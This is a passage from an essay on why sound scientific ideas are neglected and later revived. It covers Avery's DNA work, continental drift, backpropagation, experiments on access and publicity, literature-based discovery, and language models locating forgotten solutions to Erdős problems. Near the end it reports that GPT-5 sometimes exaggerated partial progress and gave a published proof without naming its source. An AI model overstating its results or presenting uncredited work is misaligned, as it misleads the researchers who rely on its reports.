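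Glass is more convincing on whether anyone could build on the paper before 1952. Chargaff read it, concluded that the DNA of different species must differ, and turned his laboratory over to measuring the differences. Lederberg spent the spring of 1944 trying to transform a fungus with DNA. When that failed, he looked for a way to cross bacteria instead, as he explained at a round table reported in *Scientists discuss historic research* (Blum, 1994). So at least two readers could use the paper immediately. The tetranucleotide hypothesis contradicted Avery's result, but a contradiction is itself a logical connection, and Chargaff could tell from it which experiment to do.

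Stent's description better fits the geneticists who worked on flies, maize or viruses. At the same round table, Hershey said that Avery's work was wonderful but had very little influence. He thought that people studying inheritance had no reason to care what genes were made of, that Avery's group refused to advertise, and that the pneumococcus was an awkward organism to work with. The paper greatly impressed the biochemist Seymour Cohen, who tried to pass traits between bacteriophages with purified DNA but gave up when the attempts failed.

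A lack of reputation doesn't explain the slow acceptance of Avery's work, since he was eminent enough to receive the Royal Society's Copley Medal in 1945 for his work on immunity. Resistance may explain part of it, because biologists treated his experiment and Hershey and Chase's so differently. About 20% of the phage protein stayed with the infected bacteria in Hershey and Chase's experiment, so critics could have raised the same objection about contamination, but hardly anyone did. This may be because Hershey, unlike Avery, belonged to the phage group. But by 1952 Chargaff had also removed the main theoretical reason for doubting DNA, so a weaker experiment could persuade people more easily. The warm reception in 1952 doesn't show which difference mattered more.

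Hershey and Chase did not cite the 1944 paper, and neither did James Watson and Francis Crick when they published the structure of DNA in 1953. But Hershey had cited it in 1946, and Watson and Crick relied on Chargaff's ratios, which came from work Chargaff did in response to Avery. The 1944 paper contributed to later research throughout, so it did not need to be rediscovered.

### Continental drift

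Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. He set out the evidence in *The Origin of Continents and Oceans* (1915), which he revised three times. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and so do many of their rock formations. Fossils of the same plants and land animals are found on continents now thousands of kilometres apart. Traces of ancient ice sheets in India, southern Africa, South America and Australia make sense if those lands once lay together near the South Pole.

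Geologists almost certainly knew about the theory. An English translation appeared in 1924, and two years later American petroleum geologists held a symposium on it in New York, where most of the speakers were hostile. One of them, Rollin Chamberlin, repeated a colleague's remark that accepting Wegener would mean forgetting seventy years of geology and starting again.

Wegener's critics had substantial objections. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents through the ocean floor, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also relied on longitude measurements that implied Greenland was moving away from Europe by tens of metres a year, over a thousand times the true rate. In the last edition of his book, he wrote that the theory's Newton had not yet appeared, and he admitted that it still lacked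 an explanation of the forces.

When geologists rejected continental drift, they lacked evidence that only drift could explain. Matching fossils on separate continents could also be explained by land bridges that had once crossed the oceans and sunk, although it was hard to see how they could sink when continental rock is lighter than the rock beneath it. The rejection is usually attributed to the lack of a mechanism, but the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed one by 1931, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust that could carry continents along, and most geologists remained unconvinced. When they changed their minds in the 1960s, nobody had settled what drove the motion.

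The decisive evidence came from the sea floor, which ships mapped in detail only after the Second World War, largely for naval purposes. In 1962 Harry Hess proposed that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. The following year Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews found a way to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses at irregular intervals, and lava keeps the direction of the field in which it cooled. If the floor spreads from a ridge, it should carry matching magnetic stripes on either side, and the distance of each boundary from the ridge should be

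distance = rate of spreading × age of the reversal

Geologists had dated reversals of the Earth's magnetic field from lava on land. If the seafloor moves one centimetre a year, rock that recorded a reversal 700,000 years ago should lie seven kilometres from the ridge on both sides. By 1966 survey ships had found magnetic stripes in this pattern, nearly symmetrical about the ridge, and within a few years most geologists accepted that continents move.

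Barber's explanation fits parts of this history. Wegener was an outsider to geology, and as late as 1963 two journals rejected a paper by the Canadian Lawrence Morley that contained the same idea as Vine and Matthews's. But established geologists accepted drift quickly once the stripes appeared, which suggests that the weakness of the earlier evidence had mattered more than their pride. Geography also mattered, as drift had more supporters in the southern hemisphere, where geologists such as Alexander du Toit in South Africa could examine the matching rocks for themselves.

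Wegener's book helped lead to some of the later evidence for drift. In 1951 Edward Irving, a research student at Cambridge, obtained Indian rocks to test whether their magnetism showed that India had moved north, as the theory required. Drift was therefore at least partly a revival. The book contributed less to the sea-floor evidence, because the researchers on the ships were not looking for drift and the magnetic stripes would have needed explaining even if Wegener had never written. Hess also changed the theory so that the continents ride on the moving rock beneath them instead of ploughing through the ocean floor.

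### Backpropagation

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up signals from the layer below and passes on a result. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and training means adjusting the weights until the network's errors are small. Doing this efficiently requires knowing how much each weight contributes to the error.

The obvious way is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see what happens, which takes a separate run for every weight. Backpropagation finds all the contributions in a single backward pass. Let a be the output of unit i and w the weight from unit i to unit j, and let δ measure how much the total error E changes with the input to a unit. For a unit j below the output layer,

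δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) · Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ and ∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = aᵢ · δⱼ

where zⱼ is the input to unit j, f′ is the slope of the function that turns input into output, and k runs over the units that j feeds. The program calculates δ for the last layer directly from the error, then works backwards one layer at a time. The pass costs only a few times as much as running the network forwards, however many weights there are.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, working backward from the output. Control engineers used similar calculations in the early 1960s. In 1970 the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his master's thesis, as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs, and he published it in English in 1976. Paul Werbos developed the method for fitting models to data in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and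 Yann LeCun had each arrived at versions of it by 1985. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper in *Nature* that made it famous.

Few people interested in neural networks knew the earlier texts. A researcher looking for a way to train a network in 1980 had no reason to read a Finnish thesis on rounding errors. Demand for such a method was also low, because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 what networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not do, and had doubted that more layers would help. The *Nature* paper acknowledged Parker and LeCun as independent discoverers and cited neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. The method was rediscovered independently. Linnainmaa and Werbos have since received credit, but the field would have had the method in 1986 without them.

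Stent doubted that discoveries are as inevitable as Chargaff implied when he wrote that what one scientist does today, others could surely do tomorrow. Without Watson and Crick, Stent argued, the structure of DNA would have emerged in pieces, from several people, over months or years. Backpropagation did emerge that way. Linnainmaa had the general algorithm, Werbos found a use for it in modelling, and Rumelhart and his colleagues showed that the middle layers of a network could learn useful features by themselves.

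Even the 1986 paper did not lead straight to success. One of its networks learned roughly a hundred facts about two family trees. Networks of the 1990s could read handwritten digits, but on many other tasks they did no better than simpler methods, and interest faded. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors for about six days. In a contest to identify objects in photographs, its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had also improved the network's design, but neither the processors nor a collection of photographs that large had existed in 1986.

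Prematurity in Stent's sense explains none of this delay, since any mathematician could have quickly connected the method to accepted knowledge. Neural network research may have lost some funding and students because of resistance and its poor reputation, but researchers would still have lacked the computers they needed even if the field had been more receptive.

### Four conditions

The ideas in these cases faced four kinds of obstacle. An idea may lack a link to accepted knowledge, an instrument or other resource, a problem that somebody wants to solve with it, or a person willing to champion it.

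| Case | Link to accepted knowledge | Instrument or resource | Problem that needs the idea | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, from 1944 | In conflict with it until about 1950 | Largely present, though purity tests were weak | Present for a few biochemists, not for most geneticists | Weak, as Avery avoided publicity |
| Continental drift, from 1912 | Partial, with no adequate force | Missing until sea-floor surveys and magnetic dating | Present in the matching rocks and fossils | Present throughout: Wegener, then du Toit and Holmes |
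| Backpropagation, from 1970 | Present | Missing until about 2012 for large networks | Weak until the 1980s | Weak until 1986, then strong |

Continental drift had able advocates for fifty years but remained a minority view, so advocacy could not make up for the missing data. The DNA result was accepted within eight years, with hardly any advocacy from Avery, because other laboratories could test it. Advocates may matter most when a resource is slow to arrive. Hinton and LeCun kept working on neural networks through years of little support, so when fast processors arrived, some researchers already knew how to use them and the method did not have to be rediscovered.

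Three cases can't establish that any condition is necessary, particularly because all three ideas were eventually accepted, which is the survivorship problem again. Hindsight also makes it easy to decide what an idea lacked, because we know what arrived just before it was accepted. Critics have made the same complaint about the concept of prematurity.

### Whether prematurity shows only in hindsight

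The simplest form of the complaint is that "premature" just means "unappreciated" and so explains nothing. Stent raised this himself, and his criterion answers it. An idea is premature if it can't be connected to accepted knowledge, and backpropagation could be connected but was still neglected.

An idea can be identified as a "premature discovery" only after scientists have judged it valid. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, describe premature discoveries as ones that people call ahead of their time in retrospect. The essays in Hook (2002), *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, are about why scientists reject some discoveries that they later see to be valid.

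Stent replied by applying the criterion to claims that were still open in 1972. Some psychologists had reported that an animal could acquire a learned task after being injected with tissue extract from a trained animal, as if molecules stored memories. The experiments were hard to repeat, but Stent noticed that few neurophysiologists had even tried, although a positive result would have been very important. He thought they were right not to try, because nothing they knew about the brain explained how a nerve could store information in a molecule or retrieve it, so they could have done nothing with the result even if it was true. He said the same about extrasensory perception.

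This shows that one can judge a claim premature without knowing how it will turn out. Avery and Wegener judged their own work in much the same way. Avery wrote that the chemical basis of specificity was undetermined, and Wegener that drift still awaited its Newton. The charge of circularity therefore fails against the criterion as Stent defined it. However, neither memory transfer nor extrasensory perception has become accepted science. One can use the criterion to predict that scientists will ignore a claim, but not to tell whether the claim is true, because it puts a result like Avery's in the same class as telepathy.

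Stent also thought that scientists are usually right to leave premature claims alone. He quoted Polanyi, who did not resent the neglect of his own theory and held that there must be a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts the accepted view. This is sensible advice for most scientists, who would otherwise spend much of their time checking mistaken claims. But if everyone had followed it in 1944, Chargaff would not have measured the composition of DNA, and scientists would have taken longer to find the link that Stent says was missing.

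Lederberg thought the real neglect came earlier. Griffith published his experiment in 1928, and for more than a decade hardly anyone outside a few medical laboratories followed it up. Lederberg wrote that biologists could have tested at least twenty years earlier than they did whether other traits pass between bacteria in the same way.

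## Experiments on access, visibility and dominant scientists

Avery avoided publicity, and many geneticists were slow to use his 1944 result. He might have persuaded them sooner if he had promoted it more, but nobody can test that. Citation records also can't show whether a surge in citations that follows a prominent citation would have happened anyway.

An experiment supplies the missing comparison. If researchers toss a coin to decide which of 200 papers to publicise, the chosen papers should on average be no better or more timely than the rest. If they then gain many more citations than chance would explain, the publicity must be responsible. In a natural experiment an outside event, such as a war or a death, does the sorting. This is rarely as clean as a coin toss, so researchers usually compare changes instead of levels:

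effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

The calculation, called a difference in differences, gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

### Cheap reprints of German books

American scientists relied heavily on German books before the Second World War. In 1942 the US government began to seize German-owned copyrights and license American publishers to reprint the books. Thirty-six publishers bid for licences, which lasted only six months, so a publisher who charged too much risked losing the title to a competitor. The average price fell by 25%, and one multi-volume handbook of biological methods went from $128 to $84.50. The publishers copied the German text exactly, because most scientists could still read it.

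In *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, Biasi and Moser (2018) tracked citations between 1920 and 1970 to 334 of these books, 274 in chemistry and 60 in mathematics. They first compared English-language authors, who could buy the reprints, with authors writing in other languages, who mostly could not. Because both groups cited the same books, differences in book quality can't explain the result. But American science grew quickly after the war, so English-language citations to almost any good book might have risen. Biasi and Moser therefore added books with Swiss-owned copyrights, which the programme could not include because Switzerland was neutral. Copyright Evidence's summary of the study, *Biasi and Moser (2018)*, gives the number of Swiss-owned books as 1,683.

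Suppose that English-language citations to the average reprinted book rose from 1.0 to 2.0 a year, while citations in other languages fell from 1.0 to 0.8. The gap would have widened by 1.2. If the same gap widened by 0.7 for the Swiss books, the growth of American science and the disruption of European science probably account for 0.7 of the 1.2, which leaves 0.5 citations a year as the effect of the reprinting. Biasi and Moser used this method to estimate that the programme raised English-language citations to the reprinted books by 67%.

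Several details suggest that access was the reason. By 1956 both rich and poor American libraries held the reprints, while the Swiss books remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Lending cards in library copies show that scientists began borrowing the reprints in about 1946, and first loans peaked around 1955, when citations also rose. Citations increased most among scientists within 25 miles of a library with a reprint. The number of patents that used knowledge from the books rose by 15%.

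It is harder to say how much of this was due to price. Biasi and Moser found that each 10% price cut was associated with a further 39% or 45% rise in citations, depending on the comparison group. At that rate, a 25% cut should have roughly doubled citations, well above their overall estimate. The reprints may also have replaced German copies that the war had made hard to get. Libraries also chose which books to buy, so some of the local effect could reflect universities that were about to expand in those subjects. However, citations near and far from the libraries had followed similar trends before the programme. In the published version of their study, Biasi and Moser (2021) still attribute the increase to lower access costs.

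Free access has had much less effect in some other settings. Biasi and Moser describe a randomised trial from 2008 in which Davis and colleagues made some articles in 11 physiology journals free to read online. Scientists downloaded the free articles more often but did not cite them more within a year. Biasi and Moser think a year was too short. Another possible reason is that most people likely to cite a physiology paper could already read it through a library subscription. *Amplifying the Impact of Open Access* (2015), a study of which papers Wikipedia's editors cite, also reports that experiments had found little or no effect of free access on academic citations.

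The effect of the reprints was also much larger in mathematics than in chemistry. A mathematician can start work with a book and some paper, but a chemist also needs a laboratory, so cheap books did not remove the main constraint. The lack of a laboratory is a case of the missing instrument or resource, one of the four conditions that held up DNA, drift and backpropagation. Books by scientists who had emigrated to the United States gained more citations than other reprints, perhaps because their authors were in the country to explain and promote them.

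Hardly any of these books were neglected. The average one was five years old in 1944, and publishers presumably bid for titles they expected to sell. Some were older, such as the 1918 edition of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry, but chemists already regarded that as an essential reference. The study shows what happens when people can suddenly afford books they want, whereas an ignored paper may be in every large library, as Mendel's was in much of Europe, without anyone wanting to read it.

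### New articles on Wikipedia

Cheap access does not help readers who have never heard of a work. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested whether a free summary on a widely read website affects what scientists write. They took chemistry topics from textbooks and course syllabuses at leading universities and checked which ones Wikipedia lacked. It covered 93% of the advanced undergraduate topics but only 47% of the master's-level topics. Doctoral students wrote 43 articles on missing topics, for $100 each. In January 2015, Thompson and Hanley uploaded about half of the articles, chosen at random, and withheld the rest.

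They could not measure the effect by counting citations to Wikipedia, because scientists almost never cite it. They compared vocabulary instead. A program turned each text into a list of word counts, v, giving more weight to rare words, and then calculated how similar two texts were:

similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Thompson and Hanley compared the articles with papers published in 50 chemistry journals during the six months before the upload and during a six-month period starting three months after it.

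The average similarity at the start was 1.48%. It fell by 0.026 percentage points for the articles Thompson and Hanley had kept back, as chemists moved on to other topics. The change was 0.033 points higher for the uploaded articles, so their similarity rose slightly. That difference is about 2% of the starting level and came mostly from papers on closely related subjects. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. They estimated 41 affected papers in Elsevier's chemistry journals and divided by Elsevier's 16% market share, which assumes that papers from other publishers responded equally. The method cannot identify which particular papers changed.

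The wording changed most in introductions and only about half as much in methods sections. Chemists may have used the articles more to describe their field than to plan experiments. But papers published within nine months of the upload mostly reported experiments already under way, so the study could hardly have detected a change in what chemists chose to do.

Thompson and Hanley ran a second experiment using the references in the uploaded articles. Papers cited in those articles went on to receive 91% more citations than papers cited in the articles the researchers had withheld. This suggests that mentioning an old paper somewhere prominent might help revive it, but the estimate is based on 107 references and depends on the statistical model. An ordinary linear regression gave a smaller difference that could easily be due to chance. A few heavily cited papers may account for much of the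 gap. Even if the effect is real, some authors may have copied the reference from Wikipedia without reading the paper.

An older natural experiment makes it easier to believe that publicity has a large effect. When the *New York Times* went on strike in 1978, its science journalists kept choosing and writing up papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the public never saw the stories. Researchers could therefore separate the effect of coverage from the journalists' skill at picking important papers. According to Thompson and Hanley, Phillips and colleagues found in 1991 that a published *Times* story increased a paper's citations in its first year by 72.8%.

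The rest of the evidence on Wikipedia is less encouraging. Thompson and Hanley also ran their experiment with 45 articles on econometrics, but left them out of the main analysis because so few people had read them. The chemistry articles drew more than thirty times as many views. *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017), a news report on the first draft, said the effect was stronger in developing countries, but the later version reports the largest effect in the richest countries and none in the poorest.

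*A Map of Science in Wikipedia* (2021) describes another randomised trial, in which Adams and colleagues (2020) added evidence on schizophrenia treatments to Wikipedia pages. They found no significant change in how often people opened the full texts. The additions did affect altmetric scores, which measure online attention, but those scores can include the Wikipedia mention itself. The trial measured reading, not later citations, so it doesn't refute the chemistry result, but it suggests that a Wikipedia mention may send few readers to the source. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, still cites the chemistry experiment as evidence that the encyclopedia influences science.

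A neglected idea would probably gain less from a Wikipedia article than these chemistry topics did, because they were standard material for graduate students and each page averaged over 4,400 views a month. An article on an idea nobody is looking for would have far fewer readers, as the econometrics articles did. Wikipedia also generally requires a topic to have received attention elsewhere before it gets its own article, which excludes many of the most neglected papers.

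### After an eminent scientist dies

Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Later researchers found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) instead studied what happens to ordinary research in a subfield when one of its leading figures dies.

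The study covered 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. Each subfield started from a paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. An algorithm in the medical database PubMed then found related papers from their words and subject keywords, without using citations. The biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, died in 2003, and the 72 papers related to his 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores made up one subfield.

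This gave Azoulay and colleagues 3,076 subfields, which they compared with 31,142 others built in the same way around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. Each comparison paper appeared in the same journal and year as its counterpart and had a similar number of authors and citations. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson.

Relative to the comparison group, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield after the death, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase among non-collaborators grew over time, and after five years it offset the collaborators' decline. It was greatest for the most influential work: their papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while those in the bottom half hardly changed. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing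 in the subfield before. Their overall output did not rise, so they were moving effort from other topics.

Few of the 452 dead scientists were in a position to block rivals directly, although Planck's remark suggests that they had been doing so. In the five years before their deaths, only three sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had instead been reluctant to challenge a leader. The increase was about 13% where the scientist's citation count was above the median, compared with 4% elsewhere. It seemed smaller where surviving collaborators held influential positions or the subfield was close-knit, although many of these differences could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues treat all the differences as correlations, because subfields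 with a very famous leader differ from others in many ways.

Outsiders could also have moved into the field without ever having felt intimidated. When a productive scientist dies, problems they would have solved remain open and become more attractive to everyone else. Studying deaths alone can't distinguish this explanation from deterrence, because a death removes both the scientist's work and their influence.

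After a leading scientist died, newcomers to the subfield did not noticeably return to its older literature. We might expect them to have done so if leading scientists had been keeping sound old ideas out. Papers by non-collaborators that drew on recent references increased by about 7%, while those that drew on older ones fell by 1%, though the true change in the second group could be anything from a 7% fall to a 6% rise. The measure is also crude, since a paper that revived one idea from 1950 but otherwise cited recent work would probably count as recent. Still, the newcomers mainly brought in current ideas from other fields. The increase came from papers that cited nothing from the subfield itself, so a forgotten paper on the same subject would not have benefited.

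### What a test on neglected papers would need

These studies show that price, publicity and powerful colleagues can change what scientists use. The same influences could plausibly keep some sound ideas out of use, but none of the studies tested whether removing such barriers revives work that a field has ignored for decades.

Researchers could test directly whether publicity revives neglected papers by taking papers that had averaged at most one citation a year for ten years, publicising a random half and waiting to see which awakened. The test would have to be very large because, in van Raan's physics data, only about one such paper in 2,100 awakened soon afterwards. If a good summary doubled those odds, researchers would need about 49,000 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. At $100 each, the summaries would cost nearly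 $5 million, unless software could write them. Researchers would then have to read the papers that cited the awakened ones to find out whether anyone had used the old idea or only credited it.

In the physiology trial, scientists downloaded the free articles more often but did not cite them more. A smaller trial could measure something more common, such as downloads, but an increase would not show that an idea had come back into use.

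## Machines that search old literature for overlooked results

Nobody can read everything, so a neglected paper may stay unread even when copies are cheap and it has been publicized. Literature-based discovery uses software to search published work for connections or results that people have missed. The field grew out of a medical hypothesis published in 1986 by Don Swanson, the information scientist who wrote of "undiscovered public knowledge". According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he found the hypothesis by comparing article titles by hand.

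### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes close up, so the skin turns white and numb. A few articles had reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells stiff. Other articles, which did not mention Raynaud's, had reported that fish oil in the diet made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later search tool, sets out how Swanson combined them:

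- A, Raynaud's syndrome, goes with B, thick blood and stiff red cells.
- C, fish oil, reduces B.
- So C might relieve A, although no article had connected the two.

The two groups of articles did not cite each other, so a reader who followed references from one would not have reached the other. But the argument gives only a hypothesis, because thick blood might be an effect of Raynaud's syndrome, in which case thinning it would not prevent attacks.

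Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah, doctors at Albany Medical College, tested fish oil on 32 patients and published the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave each patient 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then timed how long cold took to stop blood flow in a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31 to 46.5 minutes. The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known cause, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

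Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited the fish oil trial as support for his method, but the support was weak. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, cold no longer brought on an attack in five of 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. The doctors reported a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives about 0.16, so it could easily be due to chance. They also gave a different reason for trying fish oil, that its fatty acids help blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, so they may have had the idea without Swanson.

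Later evidence did not settle whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) reviewed 20 randomised trials of treatments for the condition, three of them on essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the trials were of poor quality, so the review doesn't show that fish oil is ineffective. The best-known success of literature-based discovery was therefore still a reasonable but unconfirmed hypothesis 23 years after it was proposed.

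Swanson later proposed other links, including one between magnesium and migraine. When other researchers automated his method, they found that it produces far too many candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that started from Raynaud's syndrome and ranked its possible indirect connections by the number of intermediate links. Fish oil came 1,025th, and for migraine, magnesium came 166th. Ranking by mutual information, a statistical measure of association, put them even lower, at 1,512th and 458th.

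This matters less if the searcher already has a guess. In closed discovery, a program receives a disease and a possible treatment and looks for what might connect them. In open discovery, it receives only the disease. *EpiphaNet* describes Swanson's search as beginning with Raynaud's, whereas the ranking study says he did not use open discovery in either case. If the ranking study is right, Swanson chose fish oil from all the possible treatments before he assembled the argument, and his method doesn't explain how he chose it.

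### Predicting new uses for known materials

Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) tried open discovery on a much larger scale in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They used 3.3 million abstracts to train Word2vec, a program that gives each word a list of numbers, here 200, and adjusts them to predict which other words tend to appear nearby. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists.

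Tshitoyan and colleagues then ranked materials by how closely their lists matched the list for "thermoelectric", a word for materials that turn a temperature difference into electricity. They used the same kind of similarity score that Thompson and Hanley used for Wikipedia articles. A compound whose neighbouring words resembled those of known thermoelectrics could rank high even if no abstract had mentioned it together with thermoelectricity. The method resembles Swanson's, but with thousands of B terms at once.

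To check the predictions, they trained separate versions of the program on abstracts published before various years from 2001 onwards, then compared each version's top 50 unstudied materials with what scientists studied next. The chosen materials were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. Copper gallium telluride reached the top five about four years before researchers reported in 2012 that it was a good thermoelectric.

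The eightfold figure overstates the program's advantage, because many of the random materials were obviously unsuitable. Useful thermoelectrics are nearly always semiconductors, and when Tshitoyan and colleagues compared the program's choices only with materials that had a semiconductor's electronic structure, the advantage fell to threefold. The test also counted a prediction as correct when scientists later studied the material, so a program could do well by predicting which compounds they were about to try anyway. An excellent material that nobody tested would count as a failure, which is another instance of the survivorship problem.

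Word2vec was trained only on which words appeared near one another, so it couldn't explain a prediction or check it against the text of a paper. Large language models can read whole papers and answer questions about them, and by late 2025 mathematicians were using them to search for forgotten proofs.

### Published solutions to Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed thousands of problems across many papers and letters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website and lists each as open or solved. On 31 October 2025 the site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. "Open" meant little more than that at least one mathematician had looked for a solution without finding one. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney spent time on a problem that turned out to have been solved in a 1976 paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős".

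In 2025 Sawhney gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, a screenshot of problem 339, which concerns sets of whole numbers whose sums eventually produce every number. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed it in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, too many to check quickly. GPT-5 found a published solution on the first attempt. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then had it search for solutions to every problem the site listed as open. In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), they report that it found published solutions to ten problems and useful partial results on ten more.

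The solutions had been hard to find for several reasons. Problem 515 asks whether a certain integral stays finite along some path to infinity. A 1984 paper had proved a more general result about a wider class of functions, but it didn't mention Erdős or his problem, so a search for the problem's wording would have missed it. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke, and the published review of the paper did not mention the remark. Most of the work was in an earlier paper by Pommerenke in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. Ohmori and Fujita lost much of their credit for the phosphatase method because their German papers were forgotten, and being able to translate a paper within minutes removes that language barrier.

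GPT-5 sometimes had to add a step. For problem 750, it found a 1982 theorem about a slightly different question and derived the partial result from it with a short argument. These cases are small revivals, because the old text supplied most or all of the answer. Sawhney and Sellke checked the references and found none that GPT-5 had invented, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI and had an interest in reporting success, but anybody can look up the papers GPT-5 found.

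In January 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Le and Luong, 2026) reported on a search of 700 problems that the site still listed as open. Google's Gemini model found published solutions to eight of them. GPT-5 had probably missed some of these solutions, since Sawhney and Sellke had already given it every problem then listed as open, although a few of the eight may have been added later. Mathematicians now post failed searches on the site as evidence that a problem really is open, but these eight cases suggest that one failed search isn't strong evidence.

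### When a new proof turned out to be old

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions he didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post. The paper published in November, which Weil co-wrote, correctly describes the ten solutions as found in the literature.

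Other people have mistaken a model's own proof for the first solution to a problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, both in their early twenties, used GPT-5.2 on batches of open problems. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and said that, as far as he knew, it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. Problem 397 was also thought to be open when AI solved it in January 2026. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), it had been a question in the 2012 contest to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

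By 4 January Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. The mathematician Terence Tao called it a milestone. He noted that people had already proved similar results in similar ways, and that most earlier AI solutions were later found to be in the literature already.

If GPT-5.2 reached the proof for problem 333 by its own reasoning, it rediscovered the result independently, and the 1977 paper contributed nothing. But it is hard to be sure of this with a language model. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. After several wrong arguments, it gave them an elegant proof that the number is at least half the number of points in an underlying network. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had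 given no source, although GPT-5 Pro later found Alon's paper in response to a fresh query.

Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. This is plausible, since Alon's paper could have been in the training data, but the model may instead have worked out the proof independently. Dated notes show when Correns read Mendel, but a model's training leaves no such record. An old text could therefore contribute to new work without receiving credit.

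### Counting finds and proofs separately

Early in 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October, mostly by searching the literature. The figure came from a wiki Tao started to record what AI has contributed to each problem. The researchers behind the GPT-5 and Gemini searches reported the results they found in the literature separately from new proofs.

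| Source | Proofs that appeared to be new | Literature searches |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, November 2025 | 1, with human help | 10 solutions found |
| Feng and colleagues, January 2026 | 5 | 8 solutions found |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a review of AI in formal mathematics, recommends that researchers report their failed attempts and the total number of problems from which they picked their successes. Gemini's total was 700 problems, so its 13 results are under 2%. Feng and colleagues counted five of those results as seemingly new solutions and eight as solutions found in existing literature. In August, Quanta Magazine put the counts at four and nine.

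The site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August 2026. The number solved had risen by about 145 since the end of October, but the number open had fallen by only 33, because Bloom kept adding problems. People working without AI solved some of the 145.

Feng and colleagues thought that the problems they resolved had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". Bloom similarly says in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which he co-wrote, that mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems AI solved until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques. He makes an exception for three, including the unit distance problem, a 1946 conjecture about points in a plane. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture with a new proof rather than a forgotten one, using methods from algebraic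 number theory that nobody had successfully applied to it before.

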